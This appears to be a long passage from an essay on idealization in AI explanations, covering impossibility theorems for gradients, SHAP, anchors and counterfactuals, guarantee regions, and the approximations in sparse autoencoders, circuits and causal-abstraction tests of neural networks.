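The small lending model has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of applicant and $2^8=256$ possible models. Learning that an applicant with all three features got the loan leaves 128 models. If the lender adds that the applicant would have been refused without sufficient income, the recipient learns the decision for one more kind of applicant, and 64 models remain. This explanation is informative because a random sample may include the kind of applicant it describes. But the 64 remaining models include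 every possible combination of decisions for the other six kinds, so the recipient has learned nothing about the decisions for those applicants.

When features are continuous, such as income measured to the penny, a random sample will almost never include the exact case the lender described. The same explanation is then uninformative unless the recipient knows something else about the model.

### Value and slope at one point

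A gradient explanation reports the slope of the model's output at $x_0$, with one number for each feature. Suppose that a lender's score depends on a single feature, and that an applicant's score is 0.3 with a slope of 2. Extending the slope as a straight line gives a score of 1.3 half a unit further along. But every curve of the form

$$f(t)=0.3+2t+ct^2$$

has the right value and slope at the applicant's position, $t=0$. At $t=0.5$ it equals $1.3+c/4$, which can be any number at all, because $c$ can be any number.

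Now suppose the applicant also knows that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, never exceeds 4 in size. For an increase of $t$, the score must then satisfy

$$0.3+2t-2t^2\;\le\; f(t)\;\le\; 0.3+2t+2t^2$$

Half a unit away, the score lies between 0.8 and 1.8. If the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, the applicant is sure to be approved after any increase between about 0.12 and 0.88 units. Beyond one unit, the lower limit falls below the current score of 0.3, so the slope no longer guarantees any improvement.

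The $2t^2$ limits how wrong the simple formula can be at a given distance, as the correction terms for the ideal gas law do at a given density.

A limit on the slope itself would not be enough. If the applicant knew only that the score at the starting point is 0.3 and that the slope never exceeds 3 in size, they could work out that the score half a unit away lies between −1.2 and 1.8. Learning that the slope is 2 at the starting point would not narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately afterwards.

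Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the set of all differentiable functions, and remain so if there is a limit on steepness. They become informative once there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Even a function that is almost a straight line can have a misleading gradient. The function $t+0.001\sin(5000t)$ stays within 0.001 of a straight line with slope 1, but its slope at zero is 6. LIME would recover a slope close to 1 here if its neighbourhood were much wider than the ripples, so the theorem about gradients doesn't automatically extend to LIME.

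### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other methods follow a similar pattern. These results assume continuous features that can occur in any combination.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with limited steepness | limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP scores | decision trees of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
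| Anchor rule with exceptions | decision trees of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor rule without exceptions | none of the sets studied | nothing further needed |
| Some input with a different result | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | a limit on depth, or a limit on steepness plus the score of that input |
| The nearest input with a different result | none of the sets studied | nothing further needed |

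The SHAP result covers the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from the whole population. This version's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. With continuous features, hardly anyone else shares an exact value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required scores by adjusting its outputs for inputs that do, while giving any outputs at all for a random sample of other people.

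A feature's SHAP score may not show how the model treats nearby values, even when the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, which is where SHAP ought to do best. In such a model, the score is exactly the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. But if contributions can change arbitrarily from one value to the next, we can't infer what an income of £30,001 contributes from what £30,000 contributes.

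Correlated features are a problem even for explanations of much simpler models. Günther and colleagues consider models with two features that give a constant output in each square of a grid, with an average output of zero. SHAP is uninformative for these models if the two features always have the same value, because its scores also depend on the model's output for combinations of values that never occur.

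Anchor's if-then rules come with a stated precision, the share of covered cases that get the same result as the original case. If the precision is below 100%, the exceptions could be anywhere, so any combination of results in a finite sample is possible. The definition seems too strict here. If a rule has 95% precision, the chance that ten randomly chosen cases under it are all exceptions is about one in ten trillion. Most people would ignore that possibility and find the rule useful. Günther and colleagues say they would like to extend the framework to conclusions that hold with high probability. That would help anchors more than gradients, which come with no stated precision.

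How much a counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model depends on whether it is "weak" or "strong". A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different result, and a strong one is the nearest such input, measured across all features together. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have been enough. If this is a weak counterfactual, the applicant can't tell from it whether the model would approve them at £46,000, or at £45,000 with slightly more debt.

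A strong counterfactual describes a whole region, because every input closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same result as the applicant, which is refusal. The applicant learns which changes are too small to help, but not whether someone who overshoots the target will get the loan. So a strong counterfactual can be informative in the formal sense without giving safe advice.

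The weak counterfactual can be more informative if the lender reveals more about the model. Suppose that positive scores mean approval, that the score at £45,000 is 0.2, and that the score never changes by more than 0.05 per £1,000 of income. Then, with everything else unchanged, the model must approve any income between £41,000 and £49,000 (not counting the endpoints). The applicant now has a margin for error and knows that £45,000 was more than they needed.

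Günther and colleagues write that all practical implementations produce weak counterfactuals, because they search for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest. This claim is too broad for small models, since a lender that can run its model on every combination of feature values can find the nearest counterfactual with certainty. Günther and colleagues also consider a common compromise, the smallest change to any single feature. This is uninformative for complex models, because the search covers only inputs that differ from the original in one feature, and random sampling almost never produces such an input.

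If the table lists a method as uninformative, any finite number of its explanations is uninformative too, because each one constrains the model only in places that a sufficiently complex model can adjust separately. (For anchors, the proof assumes that the rules don't overlap.) This should worry anyone who averages SHAP scores over many cases to learn how a model works as a whole, although here too the theorem rules out only being certain about it.

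### Earlier impossibility results

Researchers had already shown that the usefulness of a local explanation depends on where it is used. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the black-box model in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in how they define the neighbourhood and measure the error. LIME and the usual estimate of SHAP switch features on and off, while SmoothGrad adds small random amounts to the features and averages the resulting gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the real one.

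They derived a "no free lunch" theorem from this. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best simple model makes on any possible input. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another. It is therefore futile to look for the best explanation without first saying which inputs it should cover.

The choice of inputs also determines which explanation method performs best in a comparison. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant. LIME and SHAP did best when they set those features to zero, and SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added random noise, so the best methods in each test were the ones fitted to that kind of change.

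That theorem leaves open that an explanation could work well near the input it explains and fail only far from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even at that input. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

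A user of any method with these two properties might have to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in a feature, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin will be right half the time, whichever description is true. According to the theorem, for a reasonably rich set of models, no way of reading the score guarantees a better trade-off between the two kinds of mistake than guessing at random.

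The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. This is possible because the score also depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. Changing the model there changes the score but not the behaviour near the input.

A SHAP score can mislead a user about how changing a feature would change the output. Suppose a model computes $f(x)=x^2-x$, and across the population $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.6. At $x=1$ the output is 0 and the population average output is 0.6, so the SHAP score is −0.6. The slope at that point is +1, so a small increase in $x$ would raise the output, but a user might conclude from the negative score that it would lower the output.

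If the curve is $ax^2-x$ and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of curves like this one, the rate is between 25% and 50%.

They also give the example of a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on how the trial's patients fared. That doesn't follow in general, since the only relevant feature in the two-feature model also had a score of zero.

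They judge gradients more favorably, since gradients correctly describe a model's response to small enough changes. This is compatible with the later result that gradients are uninformative, because how small the changes must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient.

### Measurements on trained networks

These theorems cover every model in a very large set, including jagged ones that training might never produce, so they might not apply to the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and tested it by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and each of three image datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the explanations could have predicted if raising the feature would increase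 the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. No method clearly beat guessing on the images. The results were similar for neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of a feature's range.

The first of these tests put SHAP at a disadvantage by treating a positive score as if it meant that raising the feature raises the output. SHAP scores don't have that meaning, even for a linear model. Han and colleagues found that when the black-box model is linear, gradients return its weights, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If the baseline is an average applicant, someone with a below-average income therefore gets a negative score for income even when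 raising income raises the model's output. A user who understood this could work out the direction of the feature's effect.

It may also explain why LIME did better. Bilodeau and colleagues ran it with small random changes to the features instead of switching them off, which does return the weights. Still, the second test ignored the sign of the score, and SHAP did poorly there too. The image results are harder to interpret because the tests treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know what a single pixel does.

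The networks were also small, so the experiment doesn't show how well explanations of larger models would work. Some indirect evidence suggests that the model matters. Günther and colleagues note that gradient pictures for ordinary image networks often look like noise, while those for networks trained to withstand small changes in the input are frequently easy to interpret. This is consistent with their theorem, though a picture can make sense to people without being accurate.

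Even if training usually produces smooth models, so that explanations often point recipients in the right direction, a recipient can't tell whether their own explanation does. The set $\mathcal F$ contains the models that the recipient can't exclude, so a model's smoothness helps them only if someone establishes it and tells them.

A limit on complexity can also be too loose to help much. A decision tree of depth 20 can sort people into more than a million groups. SHAP meets the definition of informative for such trees, but the definition doesn't measure how much anyone learns, which could be almost nothing.

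Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an unjustified conclusion does little harm. Developers doing this work only need an explanation that suggests a worthwhile experiment.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly whenever the question is clear enough. For example, a developer might ask whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a diagnosis. If the model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The same limit on how fast the output can change would not fix SHAP, because its scores would still depend on how the model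 behaves at the baseline.

### Finding where an explanation holds

If a local explanation lacks the range over which it holds, a lender could try to measure that range without having to prove anything about the whole model. Günther and colleagues show that, for models of limited steepness, a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. In the example with a slope of 2, the second derivative has to stay below 4 only over the range the applicant cares about.

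Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, attach a box to each local surrogate. The box sets a lower and upper limit for every feature, such as an income between £28,000 and £36,000 and debts below £5,000. Inside it, the surrogate's output should stay within a chosen distance of the black-box model's. If they check 459 random points from the box and all pass, they can be 99% confident that the surrogate is close enough in at least 99% of the box, because a worse box would pass less than 1% of the time.

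A box can also show that an explanation is misleading. If a surrogate gives no weight to a feature the model depends on, the box will be narrow along that feature's axis.

Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. Havasi and colleagues prove that the number of model runs needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features. There are 252 ways for ten features, 184,756 for twenty and more than 155 million for thirty. Their method finds a large box, but not necessarily the largest. It finds a range for each feature separately and then combines the features step by step, shrinking the ranges as needed.

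The 99% is also a share of the box's volume, not of the applicants in it. If many applicants have similar incomes and debts, a large share of them could fall in the remaining 1%.

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest cube centred on the input in which the explanation's fidelity never falls below a set level. Their program searches a cube for points where fidelity is too low, then enlarges the cube if it finds none and shrinks it if it finds any. The best version of the search concentrates on areas where fidelity already looks low.

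Like any search by sampling, this can miss a small pocket of failures. If a share $p$ of the region fails badly, the chance that $Q$ random queries miss all of it is at most $e^{-Qp}$. With 5,000 queries, that chance is under 1% if one point in a thousand fails, but the search will almost certainly miss the failures if only one in a million does. Dhurandhar and colleagues give bounds that a user can estimate in practice, but these depend on how common the bad points are, which is what the user wanted to find out. If the user knew a limit on steepness, each successful query would also limit how badly nearby points could fail.

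Both methods offer applicants much more than they get now, though neither offers a proof. A lender could write that its explanation matched the model in every one of several thousand tests on similar applications, and state the limits of what it counted as similar. An applicant whose circumstances changed beyond those limits would know to ask for a new explanation.

### Idealizing towards the particular

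Sullivan observes that idealization in the natural sciences often moves from particular cases towards general ones, as with the ideal gas law, which covers every thin gas. Methods such as LIME go the other way and distort a model's general behaviour to describe one decision. Sullivan suggests that this could be a new practice, "hasty generalization", but warns that it would still need to be justified, even with a name.

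A local approximation is reasonable when it comes with a limit on its error. The small-angle rule for a pendulum, for example, replaces the curve $\sin\theta$ with its tangent line at zero, just as a gradient explanation replaces a model with a linear approximation at one input. Physicists can rely on the rule because they know how the sine curve bends. For positive angles, $\theta$ exceeds $\sin\theta$ by at most $\theta^3/6$. At 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, that limit is 0.081 and the actual difference is 0.078.

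However, physicists had to establish that limit only once, while a lender needs a new one for every explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that an explanation tested across a whole region can be reused for anyone in it. They recommend this mainly because it saves time and money. Reuse would also partly answer Sullivan, since the lender would then have a rule for a group of applicants and a tested account of who belongs to it.

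## Simplified accounts of a network's internal workings

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations rely on comparing a model's outputs, so none of them describes the steps between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study those steps. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Here, a "feature" is something the network represents internally, for example that a word is a person's name, rather than an input such as income. A circuit is a small part of the network whose features work together on one task.

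Features rarely correspond to single units. One unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the units' activations (the numbers the units pass to the next layer).

### Do these accounts idealize at all?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be "ontic", meaning that it consists of real entities. They contrast this with "epistemic" explanations, which may use idealizations to make something easier to understand or predict. They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the computations it performs, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match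 the network's at every layer. Faithfulness is a much stricter standard than fidelity, which compares only the outputs.

The definition describes what researchers aim for, and the word "closely" allows for some error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision someone wants. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more detail than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly.

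An explanation can also be both ontic and idealized. The ideal gas law, for example, is about real molecules but misdescribes how they behave. An account of a network can likewise identify real parts but misdescribe some of their behaviour. We then need to ask how large the error is and whether it matters.

A network may not have natural parts to pick out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both descriptions are mechanistic. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

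Using several descriptions of a network at different levels of detail resembles multiple-model idealization, though the descriptions need not conflict. For example, a network can have a direction for birds and more specific ones for robins and sparrows. Sometimes the descriptions are incompatible. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model's mechanism. Appealing to different purposes doesn't resolve this conflict, because the teams disagreed about which steps the network takes.

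### Activations rebuilt from sparse features

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few ingredients at a time. Researchers use it as follows:

1. Run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many at once.
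3. Look at the passages that activate each direction most strongly, and give it a label.

If $x$ is the list of activations, $d_j$ a direction in the dictionary and $a_j$ the strength with which it is active, then

$$x=\hat{x}+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, most of the $a_j$ are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Readers of the labels see only $\hat{x}$.

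Leaving out $\varepsilon$ is one distortion. Another comes from the assumption, built into the form of the sum, that the network combines a few directions by simple addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder accepts this theory before seeing any results.

The simplest measure of what was lost is the size of $\varepsilon$, but even a small error can remove information the network needs. Suppose two activations have the values 10 and 0.1, and later layers use only the second. An autoencoder that rebuilds them as 10 and 0 captures 99.99% of the squared size but loses the only value those layers use. Conversely, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some directions help to rebuild the activations but have little effect on what the network does next.

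A better test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the network and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. Language models are scored by their loss, a measure of how surprised they are by the word that comes next, so lower is better. In an invented case, the original network has a loss of 2.0, the network with rebuilt activations has 2.2, and the network with those activations removed has 10. Researchers often report the share of the damage that the rebuilt activations undo:

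$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{10-2.2}{10-2.0}=97.5\%$$

That score looks excellent, but it depends heavily on how badly the network performs without the activations. If researchers instead replaced the activations with their average values, and the loss rose only to 3, the same autoencoder would score 80%.

The remaining 0.2 can also represent a large drop in ability, because language models improve slowly as the computing power used to train them increases. An early, well-known estimate was that ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. By that estimate, a model with a loss of 2.2 was trained with roughly a seventh of the computing power of one with a loss of 2.0. When OpenAI put rebuilt activations into GPT-4 in 2024, the loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The labels therefore described a much weaker model than GPT-4, and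 they didn't show which abilities were missing.

### Replacement models and their error terms

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one layer but not how the network computed it. To trace a computation, researchers build a replacement model. They train sparse features to reproduce the output of a part of the network from that part's input, then substitute them for that part. For a single prompt, they can graph which input words activated which features, which features activated later ones, and how strongly each contributed to the network's answer.

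Such a graph simplifies the network in several ways. The new parts imitate the old ones imperfectly. The attention pattern determines which earlier words the network takes information from. Researchers usually copy this pattern from the original network and hold it fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the network attended to those words. They also remove the weaker connections, because a full graph would be unreadable.

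The natural way to judge a replacement model is by how often it gives the same answer as the original. In 2025, Anthropic's largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model chose the same next word about half the time. Errors accumulate through the layers, so the whole model can be inaccurate even when each part is accurate. If each of 18 replacements independently had a 96% chance of preserving the answer, all 18 together would preserve it only 48% of the time.

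Researchers add error terms to the graph so that its output exactly equals the network's. Without them, researchers could end up explaining a different answer from the one the network gave. Each error term is the difference between the original part's output and its replacement's output on that prompt.

This exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the difference even if the features were random. How much a graph explains depends on how much of the output comes through its features rather than its error terms. A graph in which 90% of the influence passes through labelled features explains far more than one in which 40% does, although both match the output exactly.

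Error terms restore missing detail, as de-idealization does, but on their own they are closer to bookkeeping. An error term is an unlabelled list of numbers that researchers have to recalculate for every prompt. The correction terms for the ideal gas law, by contrast, have a physical meaning, and physicists can use a coefficient measured at one density to predict the pressure at another.

It does make a proper check possible. Researchers can multiply the error by a number $\lambda$ and run the network on

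$$x_\lambda=\hat{x}+\lambda\,\varepsilon$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the original network, and at $\lambda=0$ it is the simplified one. If the answer stays the same as $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, the missing detail made no difference on that prompt. If the answer changes at $\lambda=0.9$, even a small part of that detail was essential. $\lambda$ is the kind of adjustable parameter that Luo and Chua's most exact form of de-idealization requires.

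Predictions about interventions need a separate check. When a researcher suppresses a feature in the graph, the error terms keep their values from the undisturbed run, but the real network might respond with quite different activations. Researchers can test the prediction only by making the corresponding change in the original network.

### Circuits found by switching off the rest

To find a circuit, researchers choose a narrow task, switch off parts of the network, and keep the smallest set of parts that can still do the task. This applies the elimination test to the inside of the network instead of its inputs, and it raises the same problem of what to put in place of a missing part. Researchers might use zero, an average value, or the value from another prompt, and a circuit that can do the task with one replacement may fail with another.

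The main distortion is that a circuit treats everything outside it as irrelevant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out three criteria that researchers use to judge circuits. Let $F$ measure performance on the task, $M$ be the whole network and $C$ the circuit. Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. Completeness requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when the same parts are missing from both, so for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit,

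$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter, at least when some other parts are missing.

Checking for completeness can reveal an omission that the elimination test missed. The small lending model approves people who have sufficient income and either low debt or a favoured postcode. Suppose a network implements this model with one internal unit for each of the three conditions, and an applicant meets all three. A proposed circuit contains only the units for income and debt.

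| Unit switched off | Whole network | Circuit with income and debt |
|---|---|---|
| none | approve | approve |
| postcode | approve | approve |
| income | refuse | refuse |
| debt | approve | refuse |

The circuit is faithful on this applicant, and leaving out postcode does not change the result. Only the last row shows that the network has another route to approval. Until someone ran that test, the circuit would have misled an investigator who wanted to know whether the lender used postcodes. Adding the postcode unit gives a circuit that meets all three criteria.

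Real circuits are harder to check. A circuit with 30 parts has more than a billion possible sets $K$, so researchers test only some of them. Automatic search methods usually find circuits that are only approximately good. Meeting one criterion can also make it harder to meet another, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that some networks have no circuit that satisfies all of them.

### Causal abstraction as a test

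A circuit shows which parts matter, but a researcher who says that a network follows a particular algorithm is making a further claim. Causal abstraction is a way to test it. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the terms of the algorithm should give the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

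$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\bigr)=\mathrm{Run}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ the algorithm and $i$ an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the interventions.

Their example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of objects, and the task is to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. In an adapted version of their small network, the inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 0 or 1, and the network computes

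$$a=|x_1-x_2|,\qquad b=|x_3-x_4|,\qquad y=\max\bigl(0,\;|a-b|-0.99(a+b)\bigr)$$

An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no.

For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $a=0$, $b=1$ and $y=0.01$, which means no. If we replace $a$ with its value from a run in which the first pair was mismatched, then $a=1$ and $b=1$, and the output falls to zero, which means yes. Changing the first pair from "matched" to "mismatched" in the algorithm also changes its answer from no to yes. If the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

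The algorithm leaves out a good deal of detail. For example, the network computes $a$ with two units, one active when $x_1$ is larger and the other when $x_2$ is larger, and the algorithm leaves out which one is active. This doesn't affect the answer when the inputs are 0 or 1, so the omission is a good example of minimalist idealization. On other inputs, though, the algorithm's answer can differ from the network's. If the first pair differs by 1 and the second by only 0.001, both pairs are mismatched, so the algorithm's answer is yes. The network's output is about 0.008, which means no.

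Trained networks are messier. When researchers trained a network on this puzzle, they couldn't find groups of units that matched the steps of the algorithm. They found the steps only after rotating the activations, which means describing the same activations using a different set of directions.

Geiger and colleagues believe that networks really do implement algorithms, but they also give a reason to idealize by choosing an algorithm that fits less well. Suppose a network follows the matching algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as matched. An algorithm with that exception built in would fit perfectly. The simpler algorithm fits a little worse, but it lets us say that the network misrepresented the pair, which helps explain its wrong answer. They think that routinely choosing simpler algorithms may also lead to better predictions.

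### When the mapping does the work

The test depends on how researchers may translate between the network and the algorithm. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object would count as running almost any program if the rules for matching physical states to program steps were loose enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for neural networks. If the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

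Their proof makes five assumptions:

- Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs, as with pieces of text.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The first three matter most. Every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough function can identify the input from them, work out the algorithm's answer, and select activations that make the network output that answer. The function then acts as a large lookup table, and the network contributes very little.

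The experiments used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the recipient. The experiments tested it on language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible translation, the answers after each swap matched the algorithm's every time in untrained models of every size, which had random weights. The match was less close in the two smallest models after full training. Since an untrained model has no method for choosing the recipient, the translation must have supplied it.

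Sutter and colleagues themselves offer one reply, that such a translation amounts to extreme overfitting. It did badly when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues similarly think that questions about which translations to allow are best explored through generization and prediction. Testing generalization is a good way to catch a lookup table, but the translations had worked on new sentences that reused familiar names, so a researcher who tested only on those would have seen nothing wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover how easy it is to find a translation. In the puzzle about pairs, one algorithm never scored much above 50% even with a flexible translation, probably because the translation was still too small.

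Another reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, because they are too simple to solve the task by themselves. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear translations in its experiments. The results on names give this approach some support. Scores with linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly from the beginning. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a formal argument for linear translations, and some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, which a researcher who allows only linear translations would miss.

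### Features that only look causal

Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear translation can pass the test by joining two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. One separates the inputs into groups, and the other changes the output when someone alters the network's activations along it.

Their thought experiment concerns a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the men" takes "are". An added unit records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Its value $u$ is −1 for male and +1 for female. The activation $s$ controls the verb, which is plural whenever $s$ is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so $s=-1$ throughout.

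A researcher can describe these two numbers by a different pair without losing anything:

$$p=u,\qquad q=s-u,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s=p+q$$

For "the man", $p=-1$ and $q=0$. If we replace $p$ with its value for "the woman", +1, and keep $q$ fixed, translating back gives $s=1+0=1$, and the verb becomes plural. This happens only because holding $q$ fixed forces $s$ to change whenever $p$ does. Changing $u$ alone would have had no effect, so the result wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

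This case is harmless because nobody would propose that English verbs depend on gender. The second is more worrying because researchers seriously proposed it in a benchmark for interpretability methods. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units column to the tens, and the researchers suggested that language models might also keep track of the carry. If models do, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

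Rotations did not reveal such a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that gets over 99% of these sums right. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map and found a two-dimensional plane in which the swaps worked well. They then moved the activations to points all over this plane. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and moving the activations in the perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. By contrast, when they applied the same procedure to the number of a verb's subject, a feature that models do use, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

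When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane entirely, the model's accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop is not conclusive because, as they acknowledge, networks can compensate for missing parts. The layout of the plane is stronger evidence. Together, these findings suggest that manipulating the plane is enough to change the answer, but that the model barely needs the plane for addition.

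Some researchers dispute that such findings are illusions. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors warned in 2023 about interventions that combine an inactive direction with one that the network normally leaves dormant. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and co-authors' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the earlier group had trained and evaluated its methods.

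The 2026 argument is that causally unrelated directions shouldn't be joined, whether or not either is inactive, so part of this reply doesn't apply to it. But "causally unrelated" is hard to define inside a network where nearly everything connects to everything else, and Sutter and colleagues offer only conditions that they think are usually sufficient. It would help to look at ordinary runs as well as interventions, because a real cause ought to show some influence when nobody intervenes. In the gender example, $s$ is −1 for men and women alike, so gender never changes the verb unless a researcher intervenes.

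### Familiar data and new data

A simplified account of a network can pass its tests on familiar data and still describe the network badly on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using small language models that had learned to close brackets correctly. The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

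In one study, researchers simplified the numbers that determine which parts of the input a model attends to, keeping only the few directions along which these numbers varied most. This is a common first step in visualising what a network is doing. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on patterns of brackets like those in training. On patterns unlike any in training, the original's predictions were still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from them.

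Part of the reason is that the directions with the most variation captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. Those facts were nearly enough for familiar sentences, but unfamiliar ones required finer distinctions that accounted for little of the variation. As with the activations of 10 and 0.1, an approximation that was good when measured by size left out what mattered.

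A simplified model can also outperform the original. Friedman and colleagues tried a simplification that forced the model to attend to only one earlier bracket instead of several. On deeply nested sentences, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better. Anyone who took the simplified version as a description of the original would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

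A similar pattern appeared in code-completion models trained on Java. Simplified versions matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Most of the gap came from tasks that need precise copying, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying a single component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no noticeable gap, so simplified versions do not always match less well on new kinds of data.

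These models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments simplified one component at a time, so the results can't show how often accounts of large models fail. They do show that an account's agreement with a model on familiar data is weak evidence that it will predict the model's behavior on new data.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more open about where their simplifications stop working. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a physics-like theory of how networks learn, built partly on idealized cases simple enough to solve exactly. The researchers want to be explicit about where the theory breaks down, as physicists are when they teach a law together with its limits. Their theory concerns training rather than circuits, but researchers could also publish a circuit diagram with a list of the prompts on which they tested it, the values they substituted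 for missing parts, and the changes that made it fail.

### Weighing simplicity against accuracy

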